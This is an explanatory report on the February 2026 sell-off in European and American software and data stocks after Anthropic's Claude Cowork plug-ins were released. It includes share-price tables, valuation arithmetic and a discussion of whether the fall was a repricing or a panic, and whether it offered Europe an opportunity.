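# The February 2026 AI stock sell-off as an opportunity for Europe

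## The sell-off of February 2026

In early February 2026, shares of companies that sell software, business data and legal information fell sharply in Europe, North America and Asia. Traders said the trigger was a set of work tools from Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude. Shares of RELX, a British publisher of legal and scientific information, fell about 14% on 3 February. Over the following weeks, the selling spread to insurance brokers, property agents and freight companies. According to *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI*, Jeffrey Favuzza, a strategist at the investment firm Jefferies, called the episode the "SaaSpocalypse". SaaS, or software as a service, is software that customers rent by subscription. Some European commentators, including one writing an opinion piece in the Czech daily Lidovky.cz, saw the fall as an opportunity for Europe.

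### Claude Cowork and its plug-ins

The tools belong to Claude Cowork, an agent, which is an AI system that carries out a task of several steps by itself, using files and other programs. Willison (2026) described it in *First impressions of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's general agent* on 12 January, the day it launched, when only subscribers on plans of $100 or $200 a month could use it. Anthropic had noticed customers using Claude Code, its existing agent for programmers, for much besides programming. Cowork offers the same technology to people who do not write code.

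In Cowork, a user gives Claude access to a folder and describes the result they want. Claude draws up a plan and works through it, reading, changing and creating files in the folder. Anthropic's *Cowork* (2026) gives modest examples, such as making a spreadsheet of expenses from screenshots or drafting a report from scattered notes. The company also warned that Claude might delete files if it misread an instruction, and that attackers could try to redirect it with text hidden in web content. Cowork was a "research preview", an early version for users to try, and it did not run on Windows until 10 February, a week after the worst of the fall.

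A plug-in adapts this general tool to one kind of work. Anthropic's *Customize Cowork with plugins* describes it as a bundle of written instructions for doing a job, connections to the customer's other programs, short typed commands, and sub-agents that take on parts of a task. These are all ordinary files, so customers can open and rewrite them. Anthropic published 11 plug-ins at once, free to download. Ten covered sales, finance, marketing, customer support, legal work, data analysis, product management, biology research, search across a company's documents, and the management of calendars and tasks. The eleventh was for making more plug-ins.

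The legal plugin attracted nearly all the attention. It is for in-house lawyers, and Anthropic's *Legal Productivity Plugin* explains how it works. The legal team first writes a "playbook", a text file that sets out, for each type of clause, the company's standard position, the range it will accept and the terms that must go to a senior lawyer. In the sample playbook, the standard position caps each side's liability at 12 months of fees, the acceptable range is 6 to 24 months, and a contract with no cap must go to a senior lawyer. A lawyer then uploads a contract and explains which side the company is on and what matters most. Claude marks each clause green, yellow or red against the playbook and drafts replacement wording for the yellow and red ones.

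The plug-in gives confidentiality agreements a quicker review and marks them green, yellow or red. Green ones can go straight to signature, yellow ones have specific points for a lawyer to check, and red ones need a full review. The plug-in also checks agreements on the handling of personal data against privacy laws such as the EU's GDPR, and helps answer people who ask what data a company holds on them.

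Anthropic tells users that licensed attorneys should review the plug-in's output before anyone relies on it. The default playbook reflects American law, so a European legal team has to rewrite it before use. Damien Behan of the law firm Brodies told Goodman, in *How legal tech and Anthropic are responding to the SaaSpocalypse*, that the plug-in was in effect a set of prompts that would work with any large language model. The plug-in also does no legal research, as Morningstar's *Thomson Reuters, RELX, and Wolters Stocks Crushed* pointed out, and legal research is the core of what the big legal publishers sell.

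### The companies and how they charge

Five of the six companies mentioned most often in accounts of the fall are European. RELX owns LexisNexis, which supplies law firms with information and analytics, but *AI software sell-off* (Evans, 2026) ranks legal only third among RELX's four divisions, behind risk and business analytics and Elsevier's scientific journals. Wolters Kluwer, a Dutch company, sells professional information and software to accountants, lawyers and others. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG) still runs the exchange, but in the first half of 2025 it earned 44% of its income from data and analytics and 39% from its markets business. Experian checks people's credit. SAP, in Germany, is Europe's largest software company and makes the programs large firms use to run their accounts, purchasing and staff records.

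The sixth, Thomson Reuters, is Canadian. It owns the legal database Westlaw and the news agency Reuters, so Reuters was reporting on its own parent company's share price. Bloomberg, the other main news source for these weeks, competes with both Thomson Reuters and LSEG.

These companies depended on legal work to very different degrees. Morningstar estimated that legal work made up 45% of operating profit at Thomson Reuters and 10% to 13% at RELX and Wolters Kluwer. Evans noted that LSEG's business did not overlap with the new tool at all.

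Investors connected a contract-review tool to companies like SAP because of the way software firms charge. A SaaS supplier runs the program on its own or rented computers, and the customer pays by the month or year, often a fixed price for each employee who has a login (a "seat"). Investors used to pay extra for such companies because customers tend to renew, which makes next year's revenue easy to forecast. A firm with 100 seats at €50 a month pays €60,000 a year. If agents let 60 people do the work of 100, the firm needs only 60 seats and the supplier's revenue from it drops to €36,000, even though the customer has not left and no rival has appeared. Jonathan McMullan of the fund manager Schroders made this argument on the day of the fall, in a Reuters story now available as LexisNexis' *Anthropic’s new AI tools deepen selloff in data analytics and software stocks* (2026). Investors also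 worried that customers would use AI to build their own replacements and cancel their subscriptions.

### Tuesday 3 February

Anthropic released the plug-ins on Friday 30 January. Axios' *Anthropic bolsters enterprise offerings with Cowork plugins* (2026) appeared that day, and both Goodman and the Reuters story give the same date. Other accounts wrongly put the release later. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude triggered a trillion-dollar selloff*, writing on 6 February, placed it "earlier this week", which would mean 2 February at the earliest. Marchese (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Shares Slide After Anthropic Unveils AI Tool Targeting Legal-Workflow Business*, and Maatouk (2026), in *Relx, Pearson and Informa slide as Anthropic launches AI legal tool*, reported both the launch and the fall as Tuesday's news. A full trading day, Monday 2 February, therefore passed between the release and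 the crash.

Software shares were already falling by then. SAP had dropped more than 16% in the last week of January after a disappointing cloud forecast that had nothing to do with plug-ins. The iShares Expanded Tech-Software Sector ETF, an exchange-traded fund of American software shares, had lost 15% in January, its worst month since 2008, according to Easton, Ren and Reinicke in *Anthropic AI tool sparks US$285 bil rout in software, financial services*.

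Losses grew during the Tuesday, so published figures for the same company differ. At about half past twelve in London, Reuters' *AI concerns pummel European software stocks* (2026) reported RELX down a little over 10% and SAP down 1.9%. Indyk and Masoni (2026) later reported RELX down as much as 17%, on course for its biggest one-day drop since 1988. It had recovered some of that loss by the close. The closing figures below come mostly from MoneyAM's *Late market roundup* and Reuters' *$1 Trillion Erased from Software Stocks on AI Fears* (2026).

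| Company | Main exchange | Fall at the close | Deepest fall reported during the day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters | Toronto | 16% | nearly 18% |
| RELX | London | 14% | 17% |
| LSEG | London | 13% | no separate figure |
| Wolters Kluwer | Amsterdam | 13% | 13% |
| Experian | London | 6.8% | no separate figure |
| SAP | Frankfurt | 4.6% | 4.9% |

MoneyAM reported in its text that Experian fell 8.3%, but its list of closing prices shows a loss of 185 pence to 2,555, or 6.8%. The list also ranks Experian below Pearson, an educational publisher that lost 7.7%, so 6.8% is probably the correct fall at the close. Steubing AG, a Frankfurt broker, recorded a close of 175.10 euros for SAP on Monday, and its *Morning News* (2026) gave a close of 167.00 euros for Tuesday.

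The French IT services company Capgemini closed 9.2% lower, and an index of European software and computer services shares lost more than 5% during the session, Lee and Salve (2026) reported in *Global software stocks extend losses amid fears over AI-led disruption*. In New York, the online legal service LegalZoom lost nearly 20%. The broad European indices hardly moved. London's FTSE 100 slipped only 0.3%, because mining shares rose while the data companies sank.

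### From $285 billion to $1 trillion

Press accounts put the total loss at between $285 billion and about $1 trillion. The figures differ because they cover different companies over different days.

The $285 billion figure comes from Bloomberg, where Easton and colleagues used it for the combined loss in software, financial services and asset management shares on 3 February. *Investors Panic Over Agentic AI* later applied it to an index of American software companies alone, and Goodman applied it to Thomson Reuters, Wolters Kluwer and related legal technology companies over five trading days. This report uses Bloomberg's definition.

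Reuters estimated that the software and services companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, lost about $830 billion in market value between 28 January and 4 February, which its headline rounds up to $1 trillion. They fell for six sessions in a row, at least two of them before Anthropic had released any plug-in. *Trillion-dollar tech wipeout ensnares all stocks in AI’s path* (Ford and Reinicke, 2026) gives Bloomberg's larger figure, almost $1 trillion, for the companies in the iShares fund over seven days. Neither of these totals measures the effect of the plug-ins, since both include losses from before the release. Both also leave out RELX, Wolters Kluwer and SAP, so they are a poor guide to how much European shareholders lost.

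### The rest of the month

Reuters' *Global software stocks hit by Anthropic wake-up call on AI disruption* reported that on the morning of Wednesday 4 February LSEG fell another 6%, SAP more than 3%, and RELX and Wolters Kluwer almost 3%. Most of these losses were recovered by the close, when LSEG was down 0.1% and RELX 1.3%. SAP's *Release of a capital market information* (2026) gives its closing price as 167.20 euros, slightly above Tuesday's. Losses that day were larger in Asia, where the Japanese IT company TIS fell almost 16% and an index of Indian IT companies fell 5.8%. There was a small recovery in London on Thursday, when LSEG rose 5.5% after good results from a company it controls and RELX rose 2.3%, according to MoneyAM (2026).

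That same Thursday, 5 February, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, a model that could run several agents in parallel on one project, and promoted it for financial research. This time shares in suppliers of financial data fell the most. Nolan reported a 10% fall at the American company FactSet and sharp declines at S&P Global and Moody's. In London on Friday, RELX lost 4.6% and Experian 4.7%. MoneyAM quoted Goldman Sachs describing Anthropic's announcement as "just a catalyst" for fears that had already been growing.

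In the second week the pattern repeated itself in one industry after another, usually after a small company had announced an AI product. Towfighi, in *Why the ‘AI scare trade’ might not be done*, set out the sequence:

- On 9 February, insurance brokers fell after the Madrid start-up Tuio presented an insurance app built with ChatGPT. Arthur J. Gallagher lost almost 10%. (Reuters' *From Software to Real Estate, U.S. Sectors Under the Grip of AI* (2026) blamed a different ChatGPT tool, from the comparison site Insurify.)
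- On 10 February the start-up Altruist added tax planning to its AI product, and the brokerage Charles Schwab dropped 7.4%. The reaction reached Europe too, where Cherian reported falls of 10.4% at the British wealth manager St James's Place and 6.8% at Italy's FinecoBank.
- On 11 and 12 February it was the turn of commercial property. CBRE lost 12.2% on the first day and 8.8% on the second.
- Also on 12 February, Algorhythm, a company worth about $6 million that used to sell karaoke machines, announced a tool for planning truck freight. The American freight company RXO fell 20%.

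Denmark's DSV, the world's largest freight forwarder, fell 10.5% on that last day, according to Devdiscourse's *European shares retreat from record highs as financials, industrials tumble*. The European market as a whole had hit a record hours earlier because other sectors were rising.

The sell-off also affected private credit funds, which had lent heavily to software firms. Reuters cited a BNP Paribas estimate that about a fifth of private credit was exposed to the sector. Kitco (2026) reported that by 11 February the S&P 500 software and services index had fallen 15% since the end of January.

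On 20 February, Anthropic introduced Claude Code Security, which looks for weaknesses in software and proposes repairs, and shares in security companies fell. On Monday 23 February, it said that Claude Code could modernise programs written in an old language used on IBM's machines, and IBM had its largest one-day drop in more than 25 years. The software index fell to a ten-month low the same day, down 25% since Cowork's launch on 12 January. Cherian, Shankar and Agarwal (2026), in *US software stocks climb as Anthropic announcement sparks relief rally*, linked that low to a Citrini Research paper describing a scenario in which AI layoffs push unemployment to 10.2% in 2028.

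The sell-off began to reverse on 24 February, when Anthropic held an online event called *The Briefing* (2026). It announced plug-ins made with software and data firms whose shares had been falling, among them LSEG, FactSet, Salesforce and DocuSign. The plug-ins worked through those firms' products instead of bypassing them. LexisNexis said the same day that it would build Anthropic's legal plug-in into its own AI product. Thomson Reuters shares rose 11% and RELX shares 5.5%, while the American software index gained 1.4%, a small part of what it had lost. Anthropic continued to expand its legal offering, announcing 12 more legal plug-ins in May in *Claude per il settore legale* (2026).

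## The argument published in Lidovky.cz

The Lidovky.cz commentator argued that the sell-off reflected more than nervousness about AI and that it could open an opportunity for Europe. The text does not appear in Czech-language searches, so its title, author, date and supporting reasons remain unknown. It is still possible to work out what would have to be true for each claim to hold, and to compare both claims with what other Czech and Slovak commentators wrote that month.

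"More than nervousness about AI" could mean at least two things. Investors may have had good reason to think that AI would cut software companies' profits, in which case the fall would be a repricing, a lasting change in what investors will pay for a company because its expected profits have changed. Or they may have sold partly for reasons that had little to do with AI tools, such as SAP's weak cloud forecast in January. "An opportunity for Europe" is even vaguer, because it leaves open who in Europe would gain.

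### Two separate claims

The second claim doesn't follow from the first. Even if software is losing value and Europe has little of it, Europe doesn't necessarily come out ahead. For people who buy shares, the two claims are in tension.

Bargain hunters gain most if the sell-off was pure panic, and less the more it was justified. RELX shares fell roughly 14% on 3 February, equivalent to a drop from €100 to €86. If investors panicked and the company's future earnings are unchanged, the share is still worth €100, and someone who buys at €86 gains 16% when the price recovers. If AI will take some of the company's business and the share is really worth €95, the buyer gains only 10%. If it is worth €80, the price will fall further and the buyer will lose 7%.

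Most professional opinion lay between these cases. On 13 February, Bolliger (2026) wrote in *Artificial intelligence and software* that the Swiss bank UBS considered the fall partly justified but too indiscriminate. Bolliger expected AI to strain some software companies and raise the long-term earnings of others, and so saw "selective entry opportunities". On this view, the bargains are the companies that investors sold with the rest without checking whether AI threatened them.

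A real repricing could also leave Europe worse off, because the shareholders and staff of European software companies lose if profits shrink. In mid-February, Euronews (2026) reported that shares in Dassault Systèmes, a French maker of design software for aerospace and manufacturing, had fallen about 25% since the start of the year, and that shares in Sage, a British accounting software company, had fallen about as much. If those prices correctly reflect lower future profits, the shares are not undervalued.

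The repricing alone does not show that Europe will gain; that conclusion needs another premise. Langr (2026), a co-founder of the company Rig, supplied one in *Evropa prospala softwarový boom. Proč je to nyní její největší výhoda?* ("Europe slept through the software boom. Why is that now its greatest advantage?"), published in the Czech business daily Hospodářské noviny in October 2026. Langr argued that AI has made software cheaper, so the market is repricing companies that depend on selling it, yet America is spending almost $1 trillion a year on the input whose price is falling fastest. Langr also argued that value is moving to physical goods such as cranes, turbines and chip-making machines, where Europe is strong and the United States is damaging itself.

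Langr values listed American companies that earn their money from software, internet platforms and IT services at $15 trillion to $31 trillion, depending on how much of Apple, Amazon and Nvidia is counted as software, and their European counterparts, including British and Swiss ones, at $1 trillion to $2 trillion. Europe therefore has much less to lose, but that only makes it better off relative to America. A Czech machine builder gains nothing from a fall in Microsoft's shares unless customers or investors move their money to it.

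The trade balance is a more direct reason to expect a gain. In 2024 Europe had a surplus of about $231 billion with the United States in goods and a deficit of $173 billion in services, and a region that buys more of something than it sells benefits when the price drops. But if every service in that balance became 10% cheaper and trade volumes stayed the same, Europe would save only about $17 billion a year. It would have to spend some of that on AI models, which it also buys mostly from America.

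### Who in Europe would gain

The sell-off is an opportunity for shareholders if share prices fell by more than the outlook for profits did, and if they recover while the investor still holds the shares. In Morningstar's *European Software Stocks*, Michael Field, the firm's chief strategist for European markets, said that a rebound might take more than 12 months. The gain could also go to investors outside Europe, since anyone in the world can buy SAP shares. If a Czech fund buys them cheaply from a German one, the Czech fund's gain is the German fund's loss, and Europe as a whole is no richer.

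Shareholders could also profit even if software is not cheap. In a rotation, investors move money from one group of shares to another, in this case out of American technology and into, say, European banks, energy companies or makers of electrical equipment. Those shares rise as the money arrives, but the gains last only if the companies' profits grow enough to justify the higher prices, which a software sell-off does not guarantee.

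European suppliers will have room to grow only if customers cut back on the software they already have and choose a European replacement. A panic among investors would not in itself help these suppliers, except perhaps by making a weakened rival cheaper to buy. The February edition of Erste Group's *Trendovník* (2026), a Czech digest of business trends, set out two opposing forecasts. Arthur Mensch, who runs the French AI company Mistral, said after the sell-off that AI could replace more than half of the software that companies now use. Jensen Huang of the chip maker Nvidia expected AI agents to use existing business programs and so make them more valuable. Both men have a commercial interest in the outcome, since Mistral sells AI that could replace existing software and Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone involved.

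Even if Mensch is right, the replacement need not come from Europe. The same digest reported a survey by IceWrap in which 36% of corporate IT specialists preferred to keep internal data on their own premises, up from 26% a year earlier, while the share preferring the cloud fell from 31% to 22%. They gave security as the reason. That might help local suppliers, but a company can also run American software on its own servers. And a customer that moves a contract from SAP to Mistral only shifts revenue from one European company to another.

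Specialist companies seemed to remain competitive in at least one niche, legal AI. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI May Make Analyst Groupthink Even Worse*, judged Anthropic's legal plug-in less effective than the products of Harvey and the Swedish company Legora. Olson thought many investors had used the plug-in as an excuse to sell shares they were already nervous about. If so, the fall in prices is weak evidence that any customer was about to switch.

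European users have the least reason to care about share prices. A company pays the same subscription the day after its supplier's shares collapse, and it benefits only if the new tools do useful work for less money. The firm that cut its seats from 100 to 60 keeps any of the €24,000 saving it doesn't spend on agents, while its supplier loses the full €24,000. When the supplier is European, users therefore gain at the expense of European shareholders, so it makes little sense to add both groups' opportunities together as opportunities for Europe.

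Users do not need a European AI model for any of this, which may be one reason to be calm about Europe's weak position. In *V závodě o AI jsme pozadu za Amerikou i Čínou*, published in Hospodářské noviny that June, the economist Tomáš Sedláček (2026) acknowledged that Europe was behind America and China in AI, but suggested that this might be no tragedy for Europeans. But users do need continued access to somebody's model, and companies that put it to work. Sigl-Glöckner, Görlich and Marx (2026), in *Europe's AI Strategy*, also saw the economic gain in spreading the use of AI. They wrote in June, after the US government had barred foreigners from Anthropic's most powerful model, and argued that Europe's protection against such dependence lay in its part of the hardware supply chain.

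### Czech and Slovak commentary in February

Fio banka, a Czech bank and stockbroker, was among the first to describe the fall as more than a short-term drop. Its morning market note, *Ranní přehled* (2026), attributed the losses in Asia on 5 February to talk of structural change at software companies, which AI might largely replace. The same note shows that European shares as a whole were little affected. On 4 February the technology sector of the STOXX Europe 600, a broad index, was down 2.3%, but the index was up 0.03% because telecoms, consumer goods and energy companies had risen.

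By 13 February, Fio banka was directly comparing Europe with other markets. It wrote that technology shares were the source of weakness in world markets and were less common in Europe. It said the AI theme that had driven up the technology sector was now "eating itself". This account fits the bank's figures for 12 February, when the S&P 500 lost 1.6% and the technology-heavy Nasdaq 2%, while the STOXX Europe 600 lost 0.5%. Technology only partly explained the European loss. Materials companies fell the most, after reports that the EU might delay stricter carbon rules.

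This supports a narrower claim than the one in Lidovky.cz. An index with few technology companies loses less when technology shares fall, but gains less when they rise. Fio did not suggest buying European shares for this reason.

Petr Zajíc, investment director of the Czech arm of the fund manager Amundi, came closer to doing so in an interview that Hospodářské noviny (2026) published on 18 February. He said a bubble was not bursting, because the Nasdaq was only a few percent below its record and a burst bubble would mean a fall of tens of percent. He said the big technology companies were expensive, at 35 to 38 times their annual profits, but that ratio had hardly changed for three or four years, so profits had grown about as fast as share prices.

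Zajíc's answer works well for the technology giants but poorly for software. The seven largest companies make up about half of the Nasdaq, so the index can stay near its record while smaller companies in it collapse. Amundi (2026), Zajíc's employer, calculated that American software shares lost about 20% between the start of the year and 4 February. An investor could agree with Zajíc about bubbles and still believe that software shares were being repriced.

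Zajíc saw the sell-off as a rotation rather than a bursting bubble, as AI moved through five phases. The first was chips and the machines that make them, followed by software and early products such as ChatGPT, then infrastructure such as electricity, copper cables and cooling. He expected companies with specific AI products to do well next, and a large number of ordinary users to benefit last. In February the software and infrastructure phases were happening at the same time. Most of the companies he named as examples are European: the Dutch chip-machine maker ASML, France's Schneider Electric and the Italian cable maker Prysmian. However, he did not present the rotation as a European story.

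Profit growth was another reason for investors to look beyond American technology. According to Zajíc, profits per share at the technology giants grew by about 38% a year from 2022 to 2024, while the rest of the market hardly grew. For 2026, Amundi expected growth of 12% in technology and 7% to 8% in the rest of the market. This smaller gap makes it harder to justify paying much more for the giants' shares.

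Zajíc was ambivalent about European shares. He thought that the premium investors pay for American shares had to come down, and that the discount on European ones for inefficiency, ideology or slowness was "perhaps exaggerated". European shares had also tended to fall less than American ones in bad years, though they lagged in most others. The previous year, European shares rose about 17% in local currency. Dollar investors gained around 30% because the dollar had lost some 13% against the euro, while Europeans who earned and spent euros gained only the 17%.

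But Zajíc also said Europe was caught between the side effects of its climate policy and China's technological lead, and lacked America's dominance in the industries of the future. Amundi kept its portfolios roughly neutral between regions and favoured medium-sized and smaller companies in both Europe and the United States. Zajíc called betting everything on one region an unnecessary risk. Czech savers would have missed much of any European rally because they keep about 60% of their money in conservative products such as savings accounts.

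The Slovak daily Štandard focused more on software shares themselves. Early in the month, its English-language site published Statement's *Gold panics, bitcoin falls, and artificial intelligence begins to hurt* (2026), which combined both explanations of the sell-off. The article argued that emotion was driving the markets, citing the South Korean share index, which had fallen 5% on doubts about AI and risen 5% the next day. Yet it also called Anthropic's legal tool a disaster for companies that make software for law firms, and described software companies as the first victims of the AI revolution. These explanations are compatible, because frightened investors can overreact to a real threat. But "disaster" was a strong word for a tool that had been out for only a few days. In September, Salát's *Jak AI požírá software. Tradiční programování skončilo, říká Jan Čurn z Apify* (2026) noted that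 forecasts of an immediate collapse of software companies had not come true, although their business models were changing fundamentally.

Statement's *Brutal sell-off or investment opportunity?*, which first appeared on the website of the Czech economist Lukáš Kovanda, argued for buying. It said investors were selling even companies that were fairly remote from pure software and might benefit from AI, a sign of panic. The investment bank Jefferies thought a "brutal rally" was possible. Morningstar's analysts saw room for Microsoft to rise by 50% and ServiceNow, which sells software for managing office work, by 100%.

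The article also treated the record fall itself as a key source of undervaluation, which is weak reasoning. A share can cost less than it did last month and still be expensive relative to the company's future profits. Morningstar's estimates take future profits into account, but they rely on forecasts that AI had put in doubt.

The article also argued that the $650 billion Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta were to spend that year, mainly on data centres, would pay off only if AI took over much of the business of companies like Adobe and ServiceNow. So the longer investors doubt the spending, the sooner they should return to software stocks. This holds only if AI companies have to earn their money mainly by replacing software. They might instead earn it by doing work that no software did before, in which case both groups could prosper. Customers might also use cheap AI to build their own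 programs, and then both groups could disappoint investors.

Kovanda's readers were Czech and Slovak, but every software company the article named as a possible bargain was American. Savers in Prague or Bratislava could have bought Microsoft shares, but that opportunity was also open to Americans.

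## Was it more than nervousness about AI?

Analysts disagreed in February about whether the fall was a repricing or a panic, and the companies' results over the next nine months provide some evidence for both views.

### The case for a repricing

Companies like Anthropic had mostly supplied models that other firms turned into products. A legal publisher, for example, could rent a model, add its own data and sell the result to lawyers. With the Cowork plug-ins, Anthropic offered the same lawyers a finished tool. Pejic (2026), in *If the recent AI and crypto shocks upset you*, described this as a push into the "application layer" that destroys moats, the investors' word for whatever keeps rivals away from a company's customers. If that is right, the quality of the first plug-in hardly matters, because the supplier had become a competitor whose tool would improve whenever its model did. Anthropic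 released its next model, Opus 4.6, six days later.

A firm that needs 60 seats instead of 100, as in the earlier example, spends less on software priced per user, but the effect across an industry is much harder to estimate. *The SaaSpocalypse Paradox* (Dubach, 2026) cites the consultancy AlixPartners, which put up to $500 billion of business software revenue at risk over time, and the research firm IDC, which expected pure per-seat pricing to be obsolete by 2028. Both are forecasts, and the AlixPartners figure is a maximum. Dubach also cites an analysis that attributes about 9 percentage points of the 14.7% rise in software spending expected in 2026 to higher prices for software that customers already had. That growth is at risk if those customers find an alternative.

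Habit used to protect these companies too, because staff who had spent years learning one program's menus didn't want to learn another's. Ali Ghodsi, who runs the data company Databricks, argued that this protection disappears once people can type what they want in ordinary language. Ghodsi sells AI tools, so he has an interest in the claim, but at least one large European customer, the Swedish payments company Klarna, had already acted on a similar idea. It replaced the American suppliers Salesforce and Workday with its own system built with AI.

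Some of these shares had been falling for months, which also counts against a sudden fright. RELX reached a record of 4,205 pence in February 2025. According to BÖRSE ONLINE, a German investment magazine, worries about AI then set off a long sell-off that took the share to just over 2,000 pence in February 2026. By Dubach's figures, the iShares fund of American software companies was 32% below its September 2025 peak by the first week of February. A year-long decline tied to the same worry looks like investors revising their expectations, though the new expectations may be wrong.

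Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why you shouldn’t worry about AI eating the stock market*, reported the bleakest comparison. Marta Norton of the American firm Empower Investments said the episode reminded her of how the iPhone displaced the BlackBerry. BlackBerry survived as a company, but its shares have lost 98% of their value since 2008.

### The case for a panic

Olson, who rated the plug-in below the specialist tools from Harvey and Legora, also attributed the speed at which opinion had turned to herd behaviour. Within days, investors went from fearing that AI was a bubble to fearing that it would disrupt one industry after another. Law firms could already buy a better AI contract reviewer than Anthropic's, so the plug-in showed the market no new ability. The weak point in this argument is price, because a free tool from a big supplier can take business from better products, particularly among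 customers who would never have paid for a specialist one.

Legal publishers also own material that a general model lacks. Court rulings are mostly public, but the publishers' summaries, classifications and commentary are not. The plug-in did no legal research, and an AI company that wanted to replace Westlaw or LexisNexis would have to license this material or build its own. There is some evidence that AI companies will pay for content. In the third quarter of 2026, revenue at the Reuters news agency rose 12%, which trend.at's *Thomson Reuters Umsatz steigt um 10 Prozent* (2026) attributed to higher licence income from the use of its news to train AI. News isn't case law, but the example shows that the owner of a large archive can also gain from AI companies.

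A different argument applies to companies like SAP, whose value lies less in content. ION Analytics' opinion piece *The Wrong Apocalypse* accused investors of a "substitution fallacy", the assumption that if AI can do a task, it can replace the system in which people do it. Business software also records who may approve a payment, who changed a figure and which rules apply, so that people who don't fully trust each other can work together. A new employee at a consulting firm may write a better analysis than the firm's PowerPoint templates allow, but the firm keeps the templates because they make everyone's work easier to check.

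The fund manager Janus Henderson, which Dubach cites, made a similar distinction between "systems of record" and "systems of engagement". Systems of record hold a company's accounts and other core data, and are slow and risky to replace. Systems of engagement are tools that people use directly for jobs such as writing marketing copy or answering simple customer questions, and the interface is most of the product. SAP's accounting programs are systems of record. Investors who sold shares in both groups at once were probably wrong about one of them.

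However, the ION piece ends by predicting that AI companies will learn the patterns of a whole profession from the way thousands of firms use their tools, until those firms have in effect trained their own replacement. Europe's 27 sets of regulations, strict labour laws and many languages might slow this down. The forecast depends on AI suppliers being able to learn from their business customers' work, which a contract can forbid. But if the forecast is right, it also implies a repricing, slower and larger than February's.

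Even optimistic forecasts imply a repricing of traditional software. Dubach quotes Goldman Sachs as expecting the application software market to grow 13% a year to $780 billion by 2030, with agents making up more than 60% of it. That leaves less than $312 billion for software without agents. If the growth is counted from 2025, the whole market was worth about $420 billion that year, nearly all of it software without agents. Such software would therefore shrink by about a quarter while the whole market nearly doubled. Whether SAP or Salesforce gained would depend on how many of the agents they sold themselves.

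### Could AI fail and replace software at the same time?

Vivek Arya, an analyst at Bank of America, thought the reasons for the sell-off contradicted each other. Investors were selling the big cloud companies because their spending on AI data centres might never pay off. They were also selling software companies because they expected AI to be used so widely that existing software would become obsolete. Dubach devoted an article to this contradiction, arguing that if AI is replacing software on a large scale, the owners of the data centres must be doing very well.

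The second half of that doesn't follow, since a product can be very useful to customers without making much money for its suppliers. Suppose the firm that gives up 40 seats, saving €24,000 a year, pays €4,000 for the agents that replace them. The software company loses €24,000 and the AI company gains a sixth of that. Competition between AI companies pushes the €4,000 down further. Dubach reports that the cost of AI fell by 99.7% in two years. A falling price makes it easier to replace software but harder to earn back the cost of a data centre.

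Both groups of shares can also fall because investors are unsure which outcome is coming. For example, shares in a software company and a data-centre owner might each cost €100 because investors expect a middle outcome, in which AI earns back its costs without hurting software companies. Then investors stop believing in that outcome and see only two others.

| | If AI replaces much software | If AI disappoints | Price if both are equally likely |
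|---|---|---|---|
| Software company | €60 | €100 | €80 |
| Data-centre owner | €110 | €70 | €90 |
| Both together | €170 | €170 | €170 |

Both shares fall, by 20% and 10%, without any inconsistency in investors' reasoning. But investors can't consistently price each company for its own worst case. At €60 and €70, someone could buy both shares for €130 and own €170 worth whichever way things went. Arya's argument therefore limits how far the two groups should fall together, but it doesn't show that prices in February had passed that limit.

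This argument is strongest for a company like Microsoft, which sells office software and also spent a record $37.5 billion in a single quarter on data centres and other equipment. It barely applies to RELX, Wolters Kluwer or SAP, which are not among the giants building AI data centres. Their shareholders can fear that AI will take the companies' customers without having a view on whether Amazon's spending will pay off.

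### How a small tool could move prices so far

A free set of text files seems a poor reason for a company to lose a seventh of its value in a day. But the price of a share depends on profits many years ahead, and small changes in what people expect of those years add up. A standard formula for a company whose cash payments to its owners grow at a steady rate forever is:

value = yearly cash / (discount rate − growth)

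The yearly cash is next year's payment, and the discount rate is the yearly return that investors demand for holding the share. With a discount rate of 8% and growth of 4%, a company that will pay out €10 million next year is worth 10 / (0.08 − 0.04) = €250 million, or 25 times its yearly cash. If investors come to expect growth of only 2%, its value drops by a third to €167 million, or 16.7 times its yearly cash, although next year's payment is the same.

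A 14% fall, like RELX's on 3 February, takes the multiple from 25 to 21.5, which requires expected growth to drop only from 4% to about 3.35%. In the second year the company would pay out €10.34 million instead of €10.40 million, and even after ten years its payment would be only about 6% lower than with 4% growth. Nobody could detect a difference of that size in one set of quarterly results. With growth of 4%, about 69% of the value in the formula comes from payments more than ten years away. A little more doubt about the late 2030s was therefore enough to explain the fall, even if investors didn't believe that a plug-in would take customers from RELX in 2026.

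Shares in growing companies are the most sensitive to such doubts. If the same company had been growing at 1% a year, losing the same 0.65 percentage points of growth would have cut its value by 8.5% instead of 14%. Software and data companies were exposed because investors had valued them for steady long-term growth.

The formula doesn't show whether investors were right. It also doesn't show what they were thinking, because a rise in the discount rate from 8% to 8.65% produces the same 14% fall. In that case, investors expect the same growth as before but trust the forecast less and want a higher return for the risk. "Nervousness about AI" describes that case rather well, but the loss can still last if investors remain uncertain.

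Dubach wrote that software shares were priced for an "extinction event", yet also reported that the large American software companies traded at 32.4 times their expected yearly profits. If profits roughly equal cash flow and the discount rate is 8%, that price implies growth of almost 5% a year forever. Investors who expected the industry to die would not pay that much, even though software had become cheaper than chip makers, which traded at 43.6 times profits.

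RELX is a better example of extreme pessimism. Its share price fell just over 50% from its record to the February low. The formula gives a fall of that size when expected growth drops from 4% to roughly zero, yet RELX's revenue was growing 7% a year at the time. Either investors had become far too gloomy, or the record price had been much too high.

### Other reasons to sell

Companies other than Anthropic also alarmed investors that week. Gartner, an American firm that sells research and advice to businesses, gave a weaker forecast than investors had expected. ABN AMRO's *Update Equities* said this amplified the sell-off because it seemed to confirm that AI was eroding demand for research and analysis. Disappointing news from the chip maker AMD, the ride-hailing company Uber and the Danish drug maker Novo Nordisk made the mood worse, though these three have little to do with legal software.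 Gartner's forecast is harder to classify. It reflected the company's own expectations for its business, so it is better evidence of real damage than a product launch.

Doubts about data-centre spending were growing at the same time. Lichtenberg cites a Financial Times report that the size of the technology giants' spending plans for 2026 had surprised investors. By Dubach's figures, direct revenue from AI services was then about $25 billion a year, while yearly spending on infrastructure was more than $400 billion, which works out to about 6 cents of revenue for each dollar spent. These worries helped pull down technology shares in general, but they can't explain why LSEG and RELX fell by 13% or 14% in one day.

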